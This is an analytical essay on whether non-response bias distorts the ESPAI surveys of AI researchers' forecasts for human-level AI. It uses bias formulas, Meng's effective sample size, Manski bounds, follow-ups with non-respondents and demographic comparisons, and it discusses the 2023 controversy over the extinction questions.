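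The 2023 questionnaire also gave people little chance to quit over its content. Respondents could see three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned human extinction. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and some of them may have objected to what they saw. Even if the 5% who answered a question but did not finish were all among the least worried about extinction, and another 5% who were equally unworried had skipped the extinction question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile. AI Impacts calculates that this answer is 5%, the same as the published median.

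The 2022 round is more exposed to bias from people who quit partway, since only 536 of its 738 respondents (73%) finished. Counting only completed questionnaires, the response rate was about 12% in 2022 and 14% in 2023, whereas counting partial responses puts 2022 ahead. If everyone who quit the 2022 survey would have answered its last question higher than everyone who stayed, the median for all 738 respondents would lie at about the 69th percentile of the recorded answers. Questions near the beginning lost fewer people, so this error could be smaller for them.

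## How low response becomes bias

About 85% of the researchers who received the 2023 ESPAI invitation did not respond, and nobody knows what dates they would have given. But we can calculate how large the error would be under different assumptions about the nonrespondents, and which assumptions would move the 50% year for HLMI by a decade or more.

### The gap between repliers and non-repliers

Let r be the response rate. The average answer of everyone invited combines repliers and non-repliers in proportion to their numbers:

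average of all invited = r × (average of repliers) + (1 − r) × (average of non-repliers)

Surveyors see only the repliers' average. Subtracting the full average from it gives the bias:

bias = (1 − r) × (average of repliers − average of non-repliers)

In the earlier example of a company's survey of staff journeys, 85% of staff did not reply, and their journeys were on average 20 minutes shorter than the repliers'. The bias was 0.85 × 20, or 17 minutes.

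The formula also applies to ESPAI's pooled curve, because its height in any year is an average of individual probabilities. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI an average 50% chance of arriving by 2047. If non-respondents would have given it an average of 40%, the average for everyone invited would be 41.5%, and the published figure would be 8.5 points too high.

Non-response biases a survey's average only if the people who don't reply hold different opinions, on average, from those who do. The bias equals the non-response rate, 1 − r, times the difference between the two groups' averages. ESPAI's non-response rate was 0.79 in 2016, 0.85 in 2023 and 0.90 in 2024, so the size of its bias depends mostly on the difference, which nobody observes. If the difference stayed at ten points, doubling the response rate from 15% to 30% would reduce the bias only from 8.5 to 7 points. In practice the difference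 would change too, because each additional person who replied would move from one group to the other and alter both averages.

### Response as a probability

Most people are not fixed repliers or non-repliers. A researcher may answer a survey in a quiet week and ignore the same email before a deadline. Survey statisticians therefore assign each invited person a response propensity π, the probability that this person replies. If Y is the answer that person would give, the expected bias is approximately

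bias ≈ Cov(π, Y) / (average of π)

The covariance, Cov, is the average of π × Y minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when people who would give higher answers are more likely to reply. The formula works because someone twice as likely to reply counts, on average, twice as much among the replies.

Suppose half of the invited researchers give HLMI a 70% chance of arriving by 2047 and reply with probability 20%, while the other half give it a 30% chance and reply with probability 10%. The overall response rate is 15%, and the true average forecast is 50%. Two-thirds of the replies come from the first half, so the repliers' average is 56.7%, which is 6.7 points too high. The covariance between reply probability and forecast is 0.085 − 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.01, and dividing it by the response rate of 0.15 gives the same bias.

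If propensity to respond is unrelated to the answer, the covariance is zero and so is the expected bias, even at a response rate of 1%. If everyone's propensity halves, the covariance and the average propensity both halve, and the bias stays the same. The fall in ESPAI's response rate between 2023 and 2024 therefore need not have increased the bias, as long as propensity fell by the same proportion among people who expect human-level AI early and those who expect it late.

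Raising the response rate can increase the bias. In the same example, suppose reminders raise the propensity to respond from 20% to 40% among the researchers with the early forecasts, but only from 10% to 14% among the others. The response rate rises from 15% to 27%, and the bias grows from 6.7 to 9.6 points. A US National Academies report on survey non-response found no proof that efforts to raise response rates automatically reduce bias, and notes that extraordinary efforts to get responses from a reluctant population may increase it for some estimates.

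### Why the response rate predicts bias poorly

Researchers can measure non-response bias directly when they have information about the people who did not reply, such as official records. In 2006 the survey methodologist Robert Groves collected studies of this kind and found that the response rate explained only about a tenth of the variation in bias. In 2008 he and Emilia Peytcheva published a larger analysis of 59 studies, which found that bias varied widely between estimates from the same survey. The response rate cannot explain that variation, because it is roughly the same for every estimate in a survey.

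The covariance formula predicts this pattern, since the answers to each question have their own covariance with willingness to reply. According to the Pew Research Center, for example, American phone polls with low response rates overstate the share of adults who took part in a sports or recreation organization in the past year by about 16 points, but show little bias on party loyalty or religious affiliation. People who join clubs and volunteer are probably more willing to answer a stranger's questions, while Democrats and Republicans may be about equally willing.

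The 15% response rate is not enough to tell whether ESPAI's dates are wrong. If enthusiasm about human-level AI makes researchers more likely to take part, the survey could misreport when they expect HLMI but still accurately report when they expect machines to fold laundry. It could also be accurate about HLMI but misreport researchers' views on extinction. A minimum response rate like the medical journals' would exclude accurate estimates along with biased ones.

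### What 2,778 replies are worth

The covariance depends on the units of the answer, which makes it hard to judge whether a given value is large. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the error using a correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. Let R equal 1 for a person who replied and 0 for one who did not. The repliers' average differs from the full average by exactly Cov(R, Y)/r. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(r(1 − r)). Substituting these gives

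error = ρ × √((1 − r)/r) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, among everyone invited, between replying and the answer a person would give, and σ is the standard deviation of those answers. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The identity is exact for any set of replies, however the surveyor obtained them, as long as people answer truthfully.

For ESPAI in 2023, r was 0.15 and √(0.85/0.15) is 2.38. A correlation of 0.05, which is very weak by ordinary standards, would therefore give an error of 0.05 × 2.38, or about 0.12 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits the field evenly, a correlation of this size would arise if 16.8% of one side and 13.2% of the other replied.

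Meng then asks how large a random sample, with every member replying, would have the same typical error. This is the effective sample size, and it is approximately

effective sample size ≈ r / ((1 − r) × ρ²)

With a response rate of r = 0.15 and a correlation of ρ = 0.05, the effective sample size is about 70. The 2,778 replies would then estimate the average opinion of the invited researchers about as accurately as replies from 70 of them chosen at random. At the 10% response rate of the 2024 round, the same correlation would give an effective sample size of 44.

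The number of replies does not appear in the formula. If the team had invited ten times as many people and received 27,780 replies, with the same response rate and correlation, those replies would still be worth about 70 from a random sample.

A sample of 70 is still useful. Among the 2023 respondents who supplied probabilities, the standard deviation for the chance of HLMI within 20 years was roughly 34 points, so an error of 0.12 standard deviations is about four points. The pooled curve rises by little more than one point a year just after 2047, so correcting that error would move the 50% year by three or four years, which is small compared with the 17-year gap between the two framings of the question.

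The published confidence band, however, would be misleading. With 1,714 HLMI forecasts and the same spread of answers, the band extends only about 1.6 points either side of the average, so it would miss the true value by a wide margin. The 2016 survey had 259 answers to the HLMI question, so its band would have extended about four points either side. At that survey's 21% response rate, a correlation of 0.05 would have caused an error of about 3.3 points, which the band would have covered. The larger survey is not meaningfully more biased, but it looks far more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

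The correlation of 0.05 is an illustration, and no one has measured the real one for ESPAI. Researchers can't calculate it from the replies alone, because R equals 1 for everyone who replied and so doesn't vary. To measure it, they would need to know the true average from another source.

### Surveys with a known answer

Vaccination surveys can be checked this way because health authorities count doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. All three surveys asked whether people had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

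| Survey | Typical number of replies | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook, recruited through Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse, recruited by email and text message | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos, a panel recruited by mail | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

Axios-Ipsos, the smallest survey, was the most accurate by far. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in ten of its eleven waves, while those of the Census survey missed it in almost every wave. The Delphi-Facebook intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the official figure. In April 2021 its 250,000 weekly replies had an effective sample size of less than ten.

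Bradley and colleagues attribute the success of Axios-Ipsos mainly to its careful recruitment. Small size alone does not make a survey accurate. For example, two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they examined missed the official figure.

Non-response was only one possible cause of the errors in the two large surveys. Facebook users differ from other adults, and the Census survey could reach only households with a known phone number or email address. The correlation that Bradley and colleagues calculated combines all of these sources of error. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to their work, argues that the measure does not account for survey errors other than sampling bias, and that it can increase without the sampling becoming more biased. The reply accepts their warning about large biased datasets but argues that a survey's suitability depends on how researchers want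 to use it.

Researchers can also check election polls against the results. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applies Meng's identity to a survey of 60,000 American adults before the 2024 presidential election. The survey matched its respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as sex and race, but it still underestimated Donald Trump's vote share in every state. Each state's effective sample size was between 12 and 22, including 19 for the 4,222 replies from Texas and 17 for the 88 replies from Wyoming. Meng's formula predicts this when roughly the same share of each state's population replies.

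After allowing for turnout, Chooi found an average correlation of −0.0030 between replying and voting for Trump, compared with the −0.0045 Meng found for 2016. These correlations are much smaller than 0.05, but the survey reached only 0.02% to 0.06% of voters in each state. When so few people reply, even large differences in willingness to reply produce a small correlation, and the factor √((1 − r)/r) is about 50 instead of 2.38.

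In this respect ESPAI is better placed than national polls. Bradley and colleagues point out that if bias enters only when people decide whether to reply, the relevant population is the people invited rather than everyone the survey is meant to represent. ESPAI's 2023 invitations reached 18,459 people. With that many people, a correlation of 0.05 would make the error nearly seven times the standard error of a random sample of the same size as the survey's. If a survey invited a million people, the same correlation would make the error 50 times that standard error.

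Election results can reveal bias in a pre-election poll, but no future event will provide the same check on ESPAI. The arrival of HLMI would show whose forecasts were right, but not what the researchers who didn't answer the 2023 survey believed at the time.

### The widest possible range

One response to this ignorance is to assume nothing at all about the people who did not reply. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which produces bounds instead of a single estimate. Suppose half of the repliers expect HLMI by some year, in the sense that they give it at least an even chance of arriving by then, and 15% of those invited replied. If none of the non-repliers expects it by then, the true share is

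0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0 = 7.5%

If all of them do, it is

0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 1 = 92.5%

The bounds are always 1 − r apart, which is 85 points here, and inviting more experts does not narrow them. With a response rate of 60%, the range would still run from 30% to 70%. At response rates below 50%, the bounds cannot rule out any median year, because the non-repliers are a majority and could all expect human-level AI before or after any given year.

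Election polls do no better on this test. Chooi reports that Dominitz and Manski (2024) took a poll with a published error of about 3% and found that the error rose to about 49% when they allowed for complete uncertainty about non-respondents' views. That is almost as large as the 50 points a pollster could be wrong by after guessing that each candidate had half the vote.

The bounds show that replies from 15% of a group cannot by themselves establish what the whole group thinks. But the figure for the whole group could be as low as 7.5% only if all 15,681 people who did not reply agreed on a question that splits the repliers in half. Nothing about how people decide whether to answer an email makes that plausible. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how different the non-repliers could reasonably be.

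### When early forecasters are more likely to reply

A convenient way to do so is to compare the reply rates of two camps. Suppose people who expect HLMI by a given year are k times as likely to reply as people who don't. If the true share who expect it is x, then the share among the repliers is

s = kx / (kx + 1 − x)

Solving for x gives

x = s / (s + k(1 − s))

When k = 2, people who expect HLMI by a given year are twice as likely to reply as those who don't. If half of the repliers expect HLMI by that year, only a third of everyone invited does, since 0.5/(0.5 + 2 × 0.5) = 1/3. For the true share to be half, two-thirds of the repliers would have to expect HLMI by then. The true median is therefore the year by which two-thirds of the repliers, rather than half, expect HLMI.

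The same formula also limits the error in ESPAI's pooled curve, which averages probabilities instead of counting people. If nobody is more than k times as likely to reply as anybody else, a pooled probability of s among respondents means that the average for everyone invited is at least s/(s + k(1 − s)). The average falls that low only if every respondent gives either 0% or 100%, and those who give 100% are all k times as likely to reply as those who give 0%. Real respondents spread their probability over decades, so the error for a given k would be smaller.

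This limit can be converted into years using the 2023 curve for HLMI, which passes 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and, according to Adamczewski's reanalysis, 80% in 2110. A smooth curve through these points reaches two-thirds in about 2070. The table shows how late the true 50% year could be if early forecasters were more willing to reply, and how early it could be if late forecasters were. The table's years are interpolated and could be off by several years, especially the later ones.

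| Largest ratio between reply rates (k) | Latest 50% year, if early forecasters reply more | Earliest 50% year, if late forecasters reply more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2047 | 2047 |
| 1.5 | about 2058 | about 2040 |
| 2 | about 2070 | about 2037 |
| 3 | about 2090 | about 2033 |

The forecast curve flattens after 2047, so a correction of the same number of percentage points shifts the forecast by more years towards a later date than towards an earlier one. If early forecasters are more willing to reply, as critics usually suppose, correcting for even a modest difference in willingness could move the date back by up to a decade. But researchers who think talk of human-level AI is nonsense may also be eager to say so.

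Commenters on Grace's forum post about the 2023 results discussed how large k could be. They were debating risk instead of dates, but the arithmetic is the same. About 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered whether worried researchers might have been three times as likely to reply, which would reduce the true share to about 20% (the formula gives 18%). He thought that ratio was implausibly large. The invitation had not mentioned risk, so worried researchers had no obvious reason to reply at a much higher rate, and the largest differences in response rates between demographic groups were around 1.5 to one. He wrote that at that ratio the true share could be 30% or 50%, which also agrees with the formula.

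He also argued that if views about risk could double a person's chance of replying, this would create a "piranha problem", the statistical term for the implausibility of many large, independent influences on the same outcome. If one opinion could have that effect, many other opinions and traits presumably could too, and they could not all have such strong effects at once.

The critic, who posts as lilly, answered that one cannot rule out serious bias when only 15% of people respond. She also saw good reasons to expect it, since respondents were probably younger and lower-paid than non-respondents, and more likely to work in universities and to know about earlier AI Impacts surveys. She offered no estimate of k. Manski's bounds show that she is right about what can be ruled out, but the same is true of every survey with a low response rate, including those that turn out to be accurate.

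The surveys with known answers allow a rough check on Christiano's figure. Chooi's estimates of Trump's vote share were typically 11 to 13 points off. In a state where he won about half the vote, an error of that size would arise if other voters were about 1.6 times as likely as his supporters to appear in the sample. The vaccination surveys imply a larger ratio. True uptake was near 50% in April 2021 and higher by mid-May, so an overestimate of 17 points means vaccinated adults were at least twice as likely as unvaccinated ones to be counted in the Delphi-Facebook results.

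These ratios partly reflect causes other than non-response, and political loyalty or trust in medicine may affect survey participation far more than opinions about HLMI. They also come from surveys that became well known because they were wrong. Still, 1.5 is a realistic value rather than a pessimistic one, and a ratio of two has occurred in practice. For HLMI in 2023, a ratio of 1.5 in either direction would leave the 50% year between 2040 and 2058.

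### Comparing one round with another

If the same kind of people reply each time, the bias might cancel out when rounds are compared. Christiano defended the survey on these grounds, arguing that non-response matters less for tracking changes in researchers' views, or for comparing their answers to different questions, than for any single figure.

A survey can misstate the size of a change in opinion even when non-response biases both rounds in the same way. Suppose people who expect HLMI by a certain year are twice as likely as others to reply in both rounds, and their true share rises from 20% to 40%. Among the repliers, their share rises from 33% to 57%, so the survey gets the direction of the change right but shows an increase of 24 points instead of 20.

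The two large vaccination surveys overestimated both vaccine uptake and how fast it was rising, and their errors grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 14 and 17 points by May. Bradley and colleagues note that such errors can grow even if each person's willingness to reply never changes. Early in the year, eligibility rules largely determined who had a vaccine. As more people became eligible, vaccination depended more on personal choice, which may have been more closely related to the choice to answer a survey.

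ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds may also have made researchers who were impressed by it more willing to reply. The forecast chance of HLMI by 2060 was 50% in the 2022 round and about 61% in the 2023 round, so a change in who replied would have to account for about 11 points to explain the whole shift. With a response rate of 15% and a standard deviation of 34 points, by Meng's identity, that would take a correlation of about 0.14 between replying and the forecast in 2023, and none in 2022. On a yes-or-no question that divides researchers evenly, a correlation of that size means that one side replies at a rate of 20% and the other at 10%.

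A change of that size within fourteen months is hard to believe, so most of the shift probably reflects a real change of opinion. A smaller change in participation is more plausible, and a rise in the correlation from zero to 0.05 would account for about four of the 11 points.

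## What checks for non-response bias have found

Survey teams have checked for non-response bias in two ways. Some asked the researchers who hadn't replied a second time. Others compared public facts about them, such as employer and citation count, with the same facts about those who did reply. The comparisons suggest that the published dates for human-level AI are, if anything, slightly too late, whereas critics usually suspect they are too early. But researchers with similar careers can disagree about AI, and very few non-repliers have told anyone what they think.

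### Going back to people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would be less willing to answer. They randomly picked 28 non-repliers, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged each by personal email to respond, explaining that an answer would help in understanding bias. They did not follow up with the AGI group, which already seemed to lean towards early dates, or with the Greek association, whose members' replies they could not trace to individuals.

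Three people answered. Müller and Bostrom published only the differences between these new answers and the earlier ones, but adding the differences to each group's averages recovers the dates. The two most-cited authors gave, on average, 2015 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2025 for a 50% chance and 2030 for a 90% chance. Their group's median for a 50% chance was 2050. The person from the philosophy conference gave about 2031 for a 10% chance and a year in the 2240s for a 90% chance. For a 50% chance, the two published differences are inconsistent and imply either 2083 or 2103. That group's median was 2048.

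Müller and Bostrom reported finding no support for the worry that non-repliers expect HLMI later, but acknowledged that their sample was too small for a confident judgment. Three answers provide almost no evidence. If 70% of non-repliers expected HLMI later than the typical replier did, at least two of three picked at random would still expect it earlier about one time in five. The follow-up also had a lower response rate than the original survey, since 25 of the 28 people contacted did not answer, and its personal plea probably worked better on busy people than on hostile ones.

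One hostile non-respondent was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, author of *What Computers Can't Do* and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference. He wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided, and that the exercise was a waste of time. The invitation letter had urged people with this view to take part. He would surely have given a very late date or "never", so his refusal made the published dates earlier. Other non-replies from that conference probably did not bias the results. Several came from people who had attended only a workshop on the web and philosophy, and who may have had no opinion about HLMI.

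Walsh objected to the people who did answer. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, he pointed out that 64% of the delegates at the AGI conference had completed the questionnaire, against 31% of everyone invited, and that they typically gave earlier dates than the other groups. (Müller and Bostrom round the same 72 out of 111 to 65%.)

Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, adjusts for the AGI group's higher response rate and moves the mean 50% year from 2081 to 2087. The median would also move later, from 2040 to at most 2050, because the four groups' medians range from 2040 to 2050. This correction assumes that the people in each group who didn't reply have similar views to those who did. It also gives nearly half of the weight to the Greek association, where 26 people answered.

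Walsh suspected that experts outside the AGI community would be more cautious, and his 2017 survey seemed to confirm it. The median AI expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and the median roboticist by 2065. But he reports only how many people replied, not how many he invited, and he sent questionnaires to roboticists until he had at least a hundred replies. His respondents may therefore be as unusual as the ones he criticized, but biased toward later dates.

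Walsh also describes an earlier attempt to test the Müller and Bostrom results. In March 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 80 (41%) replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. The comparison is loose because Etzioni asked about superintelligence instead of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and offered only four answers. Walsh thought the answers resembled Müller and Bostrom's if read as dates for a 90% chance of HLMI. A larger share said "never" in Etzioni's survey, 25% against 16.5%. This fits the idea that eminent skeptics were missing from the earlier survey, but it could equally be because superintelligence is a harder milestone than HLMI.

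### People who answered once and then stopped

The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* provides a rarer kind of evidence, because the researchers already had forecasts from some of the people who didn't reply. Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 participants in the 2016 ESPAI. Eighty-four replied, and 49 of them gave HLMI forecasts that the team could match to their 2016 answers. If people who expected HLMI early were more likely to reply, those 49 should have given earlier dates in 2016 than the group as a whole.

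The 49 people from the 2016 round who later replied again had given slightly later dates in 2016 than the whole group. Pooled by the same method, their 2016 answers put the 50% year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2062, compared with 2058 for everyone in that round. The difference was larger for the near future. The 49 had given HLMI a 15% chance of arriving by 2040, and the whole group had given it 22%.

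With only 49 people, a difference of this size could easily be chance. The comparison also covers only people who had agreed to answer once, so it leaves out anyone who, like Dreyfus, refuses every time. It is still the most direct evidence available on whether repliers and non-repliers disagree about dates, and it gives no sign that people who expect human-level AI sooner are more willing to reply.

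Region may explain part of the difference in forecasts between researchers who replied again and those who did not. Researchers with first degrees from Asia, who tend to expect HLMI sooner, made up 14% of those who replied again and 29% of those who did not.

In the 2024 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts gave people who had not replied a link they could click to say why they did not want to take part. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, only twelve people used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent outcomes they expected from such research, including helping people who want to slow AI down and drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. AI Impacts also warns in the FAQ that an answer such as "no time" can hide an opinion, because the same person might have found time if the subject had worried them more.

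Katja Grace suggests on this basis that objections of principle could account for something like 10% of non-replies, though she thinks the true share is probably lower. Even 10% would change the dates only modestly. Suppose a tenth of non-repliers refused because they consider human-level AI a fantasy and would have given it no chance of arriving by the published 50% year, while the other non-repliers think like the repliers. The 2023 response rate was 15%, so these objectors would be 8.5% of everyone invited, and the average probability by that year would be about 46% instead of 50%. On the 2023 curve, this would make the 50% date about four years later.

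### Comparing what the public record shows

Three teams have compared repliers with a random sample of non-repliers, using websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. The table gives the main results. In cells with two figures, the first is for repliers and the second for non-repliers. The h-index measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. Someone with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

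| | ESPAI, 2016 | 2019 survey | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compared | 406 / 399 | 524 / 446 | 369 / 589 |
| Women | 5.4% / 10.0% | 9% / 11% | 66% as common among repliers |
| First degree from Asia | 30.5% / 34.3% | 39% / 43% | Replied at 84% of the average rate |
| Citations | Average 2,741 / 4,528 | Average h-index 14.4 / 19.7 | People with at least 1,000 replied at 69% of the average rate |
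| Career stage | 8.6 / 11.1 years in the field | 33% / 20% were PhD students | – |
| Works in academia | – | 80% / 68% | – |
| Works in industry | – | 35% / 36% | 61% as common among repliers |

The 2019 figure for women includes anyone the researchers did not classify as male. The two workplace shares add up to more than 100% because some people work in both.

Across the samples, repliers are younger and less cited than non-repliers, and women answer less often than men. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls the 2016 differences small. That is fair for region, where chance could explain the gaps, but it understates the differences in gender and seniority. Women were only about half as common among repliers as among non-repliers, and the difference in seniority was highly significant (p = .00006). Zhang and colleagues found that a lower h-index and an academic job still predicted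 replying after controlling for other characteristics, but they saw no "concerning levels of response bias".

These comparisons have weaknesses. The 2023 team describes its data as best guesses from public sources, and people with little public information about them are harder to classify. In 2016 the researchers could not find out where 12.5% of non-repliers and 8.4% of repliers had taken their first degree. The 2019 comparison has a larger weakness, because it covers all 524 people who replied, including 228 who gave no usable forecast. Nobody has compared the 296 who gave one with everyone else.

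### Which way each difference pushes the date

For each under-represented group, the error in the survey's estimated date is roughly the share of people missing from the sample multiplied by the difference between their dates and everyone else's.

Region is the one characteristic with a clear effect. In 2023 respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, and they made up 39% of the respondents whose HLMI forecasts Grace and colleagues broke down by region. If they replied at 84% of the average rate, their true share of the invited researchers was about 46%. The published date is then too late by approximately

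(0.46 − 0.39) × 11 years ≈ 0.8 years

The 84% figure is slightly uncertain because the 2023 paper applies it to "people in Asia", while the AI Impacts FAQ applies it to people who took their first degree there. These groups differ because many researchers with Asian degrees now work elsewhere. Under either definition, a sample without this distortion would give an earlier date, as the FAQ concludes.

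The 2016 and 2019 surveys point the same way. In 2016 the Asian group was about three percentage points short of its true share, and its forecast was 44 years earlier than the North American one, which would make the published date about a year late. In 2019 the under-representation was similar and the gap in dates smaller. (Zhang and colleagues put that gap at 49%, but their regression coefficient, −0.47 on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a wait about 38% shorter.)

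The direction of any bias from women's lower response rate is unknown. In 2023, women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, both good and bad, but Grace and colleagues report no significant difference between the dates women and men gave. In the 2016 regression, women expected a wait about 22% shorter than men did, but the margin of error is so wide that the true difference could be large in either direction. Women make up only about one in ten of the people compared. If they were a tenth of repliers and 66% as common among repliers as among non-repliers, their true share would be about 14%. Correcting for this would move the date by less than half a year, even if women expected HLMI ten years earlier or later than men.

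The absence of industry researchers could matter most. Grace and colleagues found no significant link in the 2023 survey between where respondents worked and the dates they gave. In 2019, academics expected a wait between 9% and 19% longer than others did, depending on the statistical model, but this difference was also within the margin of error. If there is a real difference, industry researchers probably expect HLMI sooner, so their absence makes the published date too late. Suppose they made up a quarter of the 2023 respondents. They would then be about 39% of everyone invited, and if their dates were ten years earlier than everyone else's, the published date would be about 1.4 years too late.

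Highly cited researchers also reply less often, but neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts in 2016 or 2023. This is weak reassurance, because the 2023 analysis had only 53 to 63 people in each quarter of the citation ranking. Forecasts vary so much that two groups of that size could differ by about 12 percentage points, or roughly six years, without the difference being statistically significant. However, if highly cited researchers were a fifth of respondents, a six-year difference would move the overall date by only about half a year.

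Even if all of these errors were in the same direction, they would add up to about three years, far less than the 17-year gap between the results from the two ways of asking the HLMI question.

### Why similar careers do not mean similar opinions

These small corrections account only for characteristics that the survey teams looked up. In the earlier example, the half of the researchers who expect HLMI early are twice as likely to reply as the other half. If both halves had the same mix of men and women, professors and students, and Americans and Chinese, repliers and non-repliers would not differ on any of these characteristics, but the survey would still overstate the average forecast by 6.7 percentage points.

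Comparing respondents and non-respondents using public records can miss bias when a person's opinion affects the decision to reply. Two men of the same age, with the same doctoral supervisor and similar citation counts, would look the same in those records. But one might reply because he finds the future of AI fascinating, while the other ignores the invitation because he thinks the subject is hype. The 2016 team wrote that they could not rule out bias from "unmeasured variables" and could exclude only a large bias due to the variables they had measured.

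The characteristics in these comparisons are also poor guides to what researchers think about HLMI. In the 2016 regression, region and the framing of the question predicted the date a person gave, while sex, citations and seniority did not. In 2019 the demographic predictors were so weak that none would have survived a standard correction for testing many variables at once. A team therefore learns very little about whether repliers and non-repliers expect similar dates by comparing their citation counts, even when the counts differ greatly, as they did in 2016. The 2024 election poll that matched its sample on sex and race had the same weakness.

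Demographic checks would be much more useful if teams could look up something closely tied to opinion, such as a researcher's published remarks about timelines, but most researchers have made none.

### Interest in the subject

Many people suspect that those who care a great deal about the future of AI are over-represented among respondents. ESPAI's closest substitute for a measure of opinion is a question about prior interest. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues conclude that people who treat the subject as an ideological issue cannot be a large part of the sample.

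The 7.6% of respondents who had thought a great deal about timing can have biased the forecast only to a limited extent. Suppose they were all certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, and that none of them belonged in the sample. Without them, the average probability for 2047 would fall from 50% to about 46%, and the year when it reaches 50% would move to around 2051. The true error from this source is smaller, because real enthusiasts are less certain than that and some of them belong in the sample.

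The reassurance depends on counting only the top answer on the scale, "a great deal". In 2016, 8% of respondents chose that answer for the timing of HLMI, and another 31% chose the next one down, "a lot". The questionnaire illustrated "a lot", for social impacts, with "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". Nearly four in ten respondents had therefore given the question serious thought. If the same share of the wider field has done so, interest in the topic didn't skew the sample. If the true share is two in ten, interested researchers were about two and a half times as likely to reply as other researchers. Nobody has asked the researchers who didn't reply, so nobody knows which share is closer, and the 7.6% figure has no benchmark either.

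Interested researchers may not favor early dates. Someone can think hard about HLMI and conclude that it is a century away, much as Dreyfus thought hard about AI and came to doubt the whole enterprise. Comparing the dates given by respondents who had thought a lot about the subject with those given by respondents who had thought little would test this. The 2023 paper makes that comparison for outcomes such as extinction, but it breaks down HLMI dates only by region, time in the field and citations. The anonymized data are public, so anyone could make the comparison for HLMI dates too.

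The 2023 paper also compares respondents by where they publish. Those with a paper at NeurIPS or ICML, the venues used in earlier rounds, and those from the four added venues gave 50% years for HLMI within about three months of each other. For most of the narrower tasks, the two groups were less than half a year apart. For FAOL they differed by 6.3 years, which is small relative to the forecast wait of 93 years. The groups work in somewhat different parts of AI, so the agreement suggests that a researcher's specialty has little effect on their HLMI date. But the comparison includes only people who replied. If the same kind of person replies at every venue, the venues will agree even if that kind of person is unrepresentative.

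### The dispute over the 2023 survey

Public debate about ESPAI has mostly been about extinction rather than when human-level AI will arrive. In January 2024, headlines around the world reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* then quoted researchers who thought the survey leaned towards alarm.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher takes for granted. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. He thought the questions encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without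 specifying how it would happen. Because he answered the survey, his objection concerns the questions and not non-response.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She guessed that the survey would attract junior people with less email and people keen to make their voices heard. Highly cited researchers do reply less often, which fits the first part of her guess, but their absence seems to matter little for the extinction figures. In 2023, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, as did 59.0% of those with at least 1,000 citations. The share was lower, at 48.0%, among people with twenty or more years in their field. Mitchell also criticized the choice of venues, which omitted the main conferences on AI ethics.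 Comparing the six technical venues can't show how authors at those conferences would have answered.

Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its priorities. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she has written at length against the argument that AI will drive humanity extinct. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that much of the survey's funding went to paying respondents in order to reduce non-response bias, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on this and then create the bias deliberately. This is a good argument against deliberate bias, but it doesn't settle whether researchers who distrust the funders didn't respond.

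The most detailed exchange took place under the forum post in which Grace presented the results. The critic lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risk, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. She thought bias was especially likely because the content was loaded. Christiano replied that the invitation had not mentioned risk. He also argued that payment left less room for selection by opinion, since people who answer for the money have less need to care about the topic, though payment might attract more academics and junior staff. The 2023 comparison found both groups over-represented.

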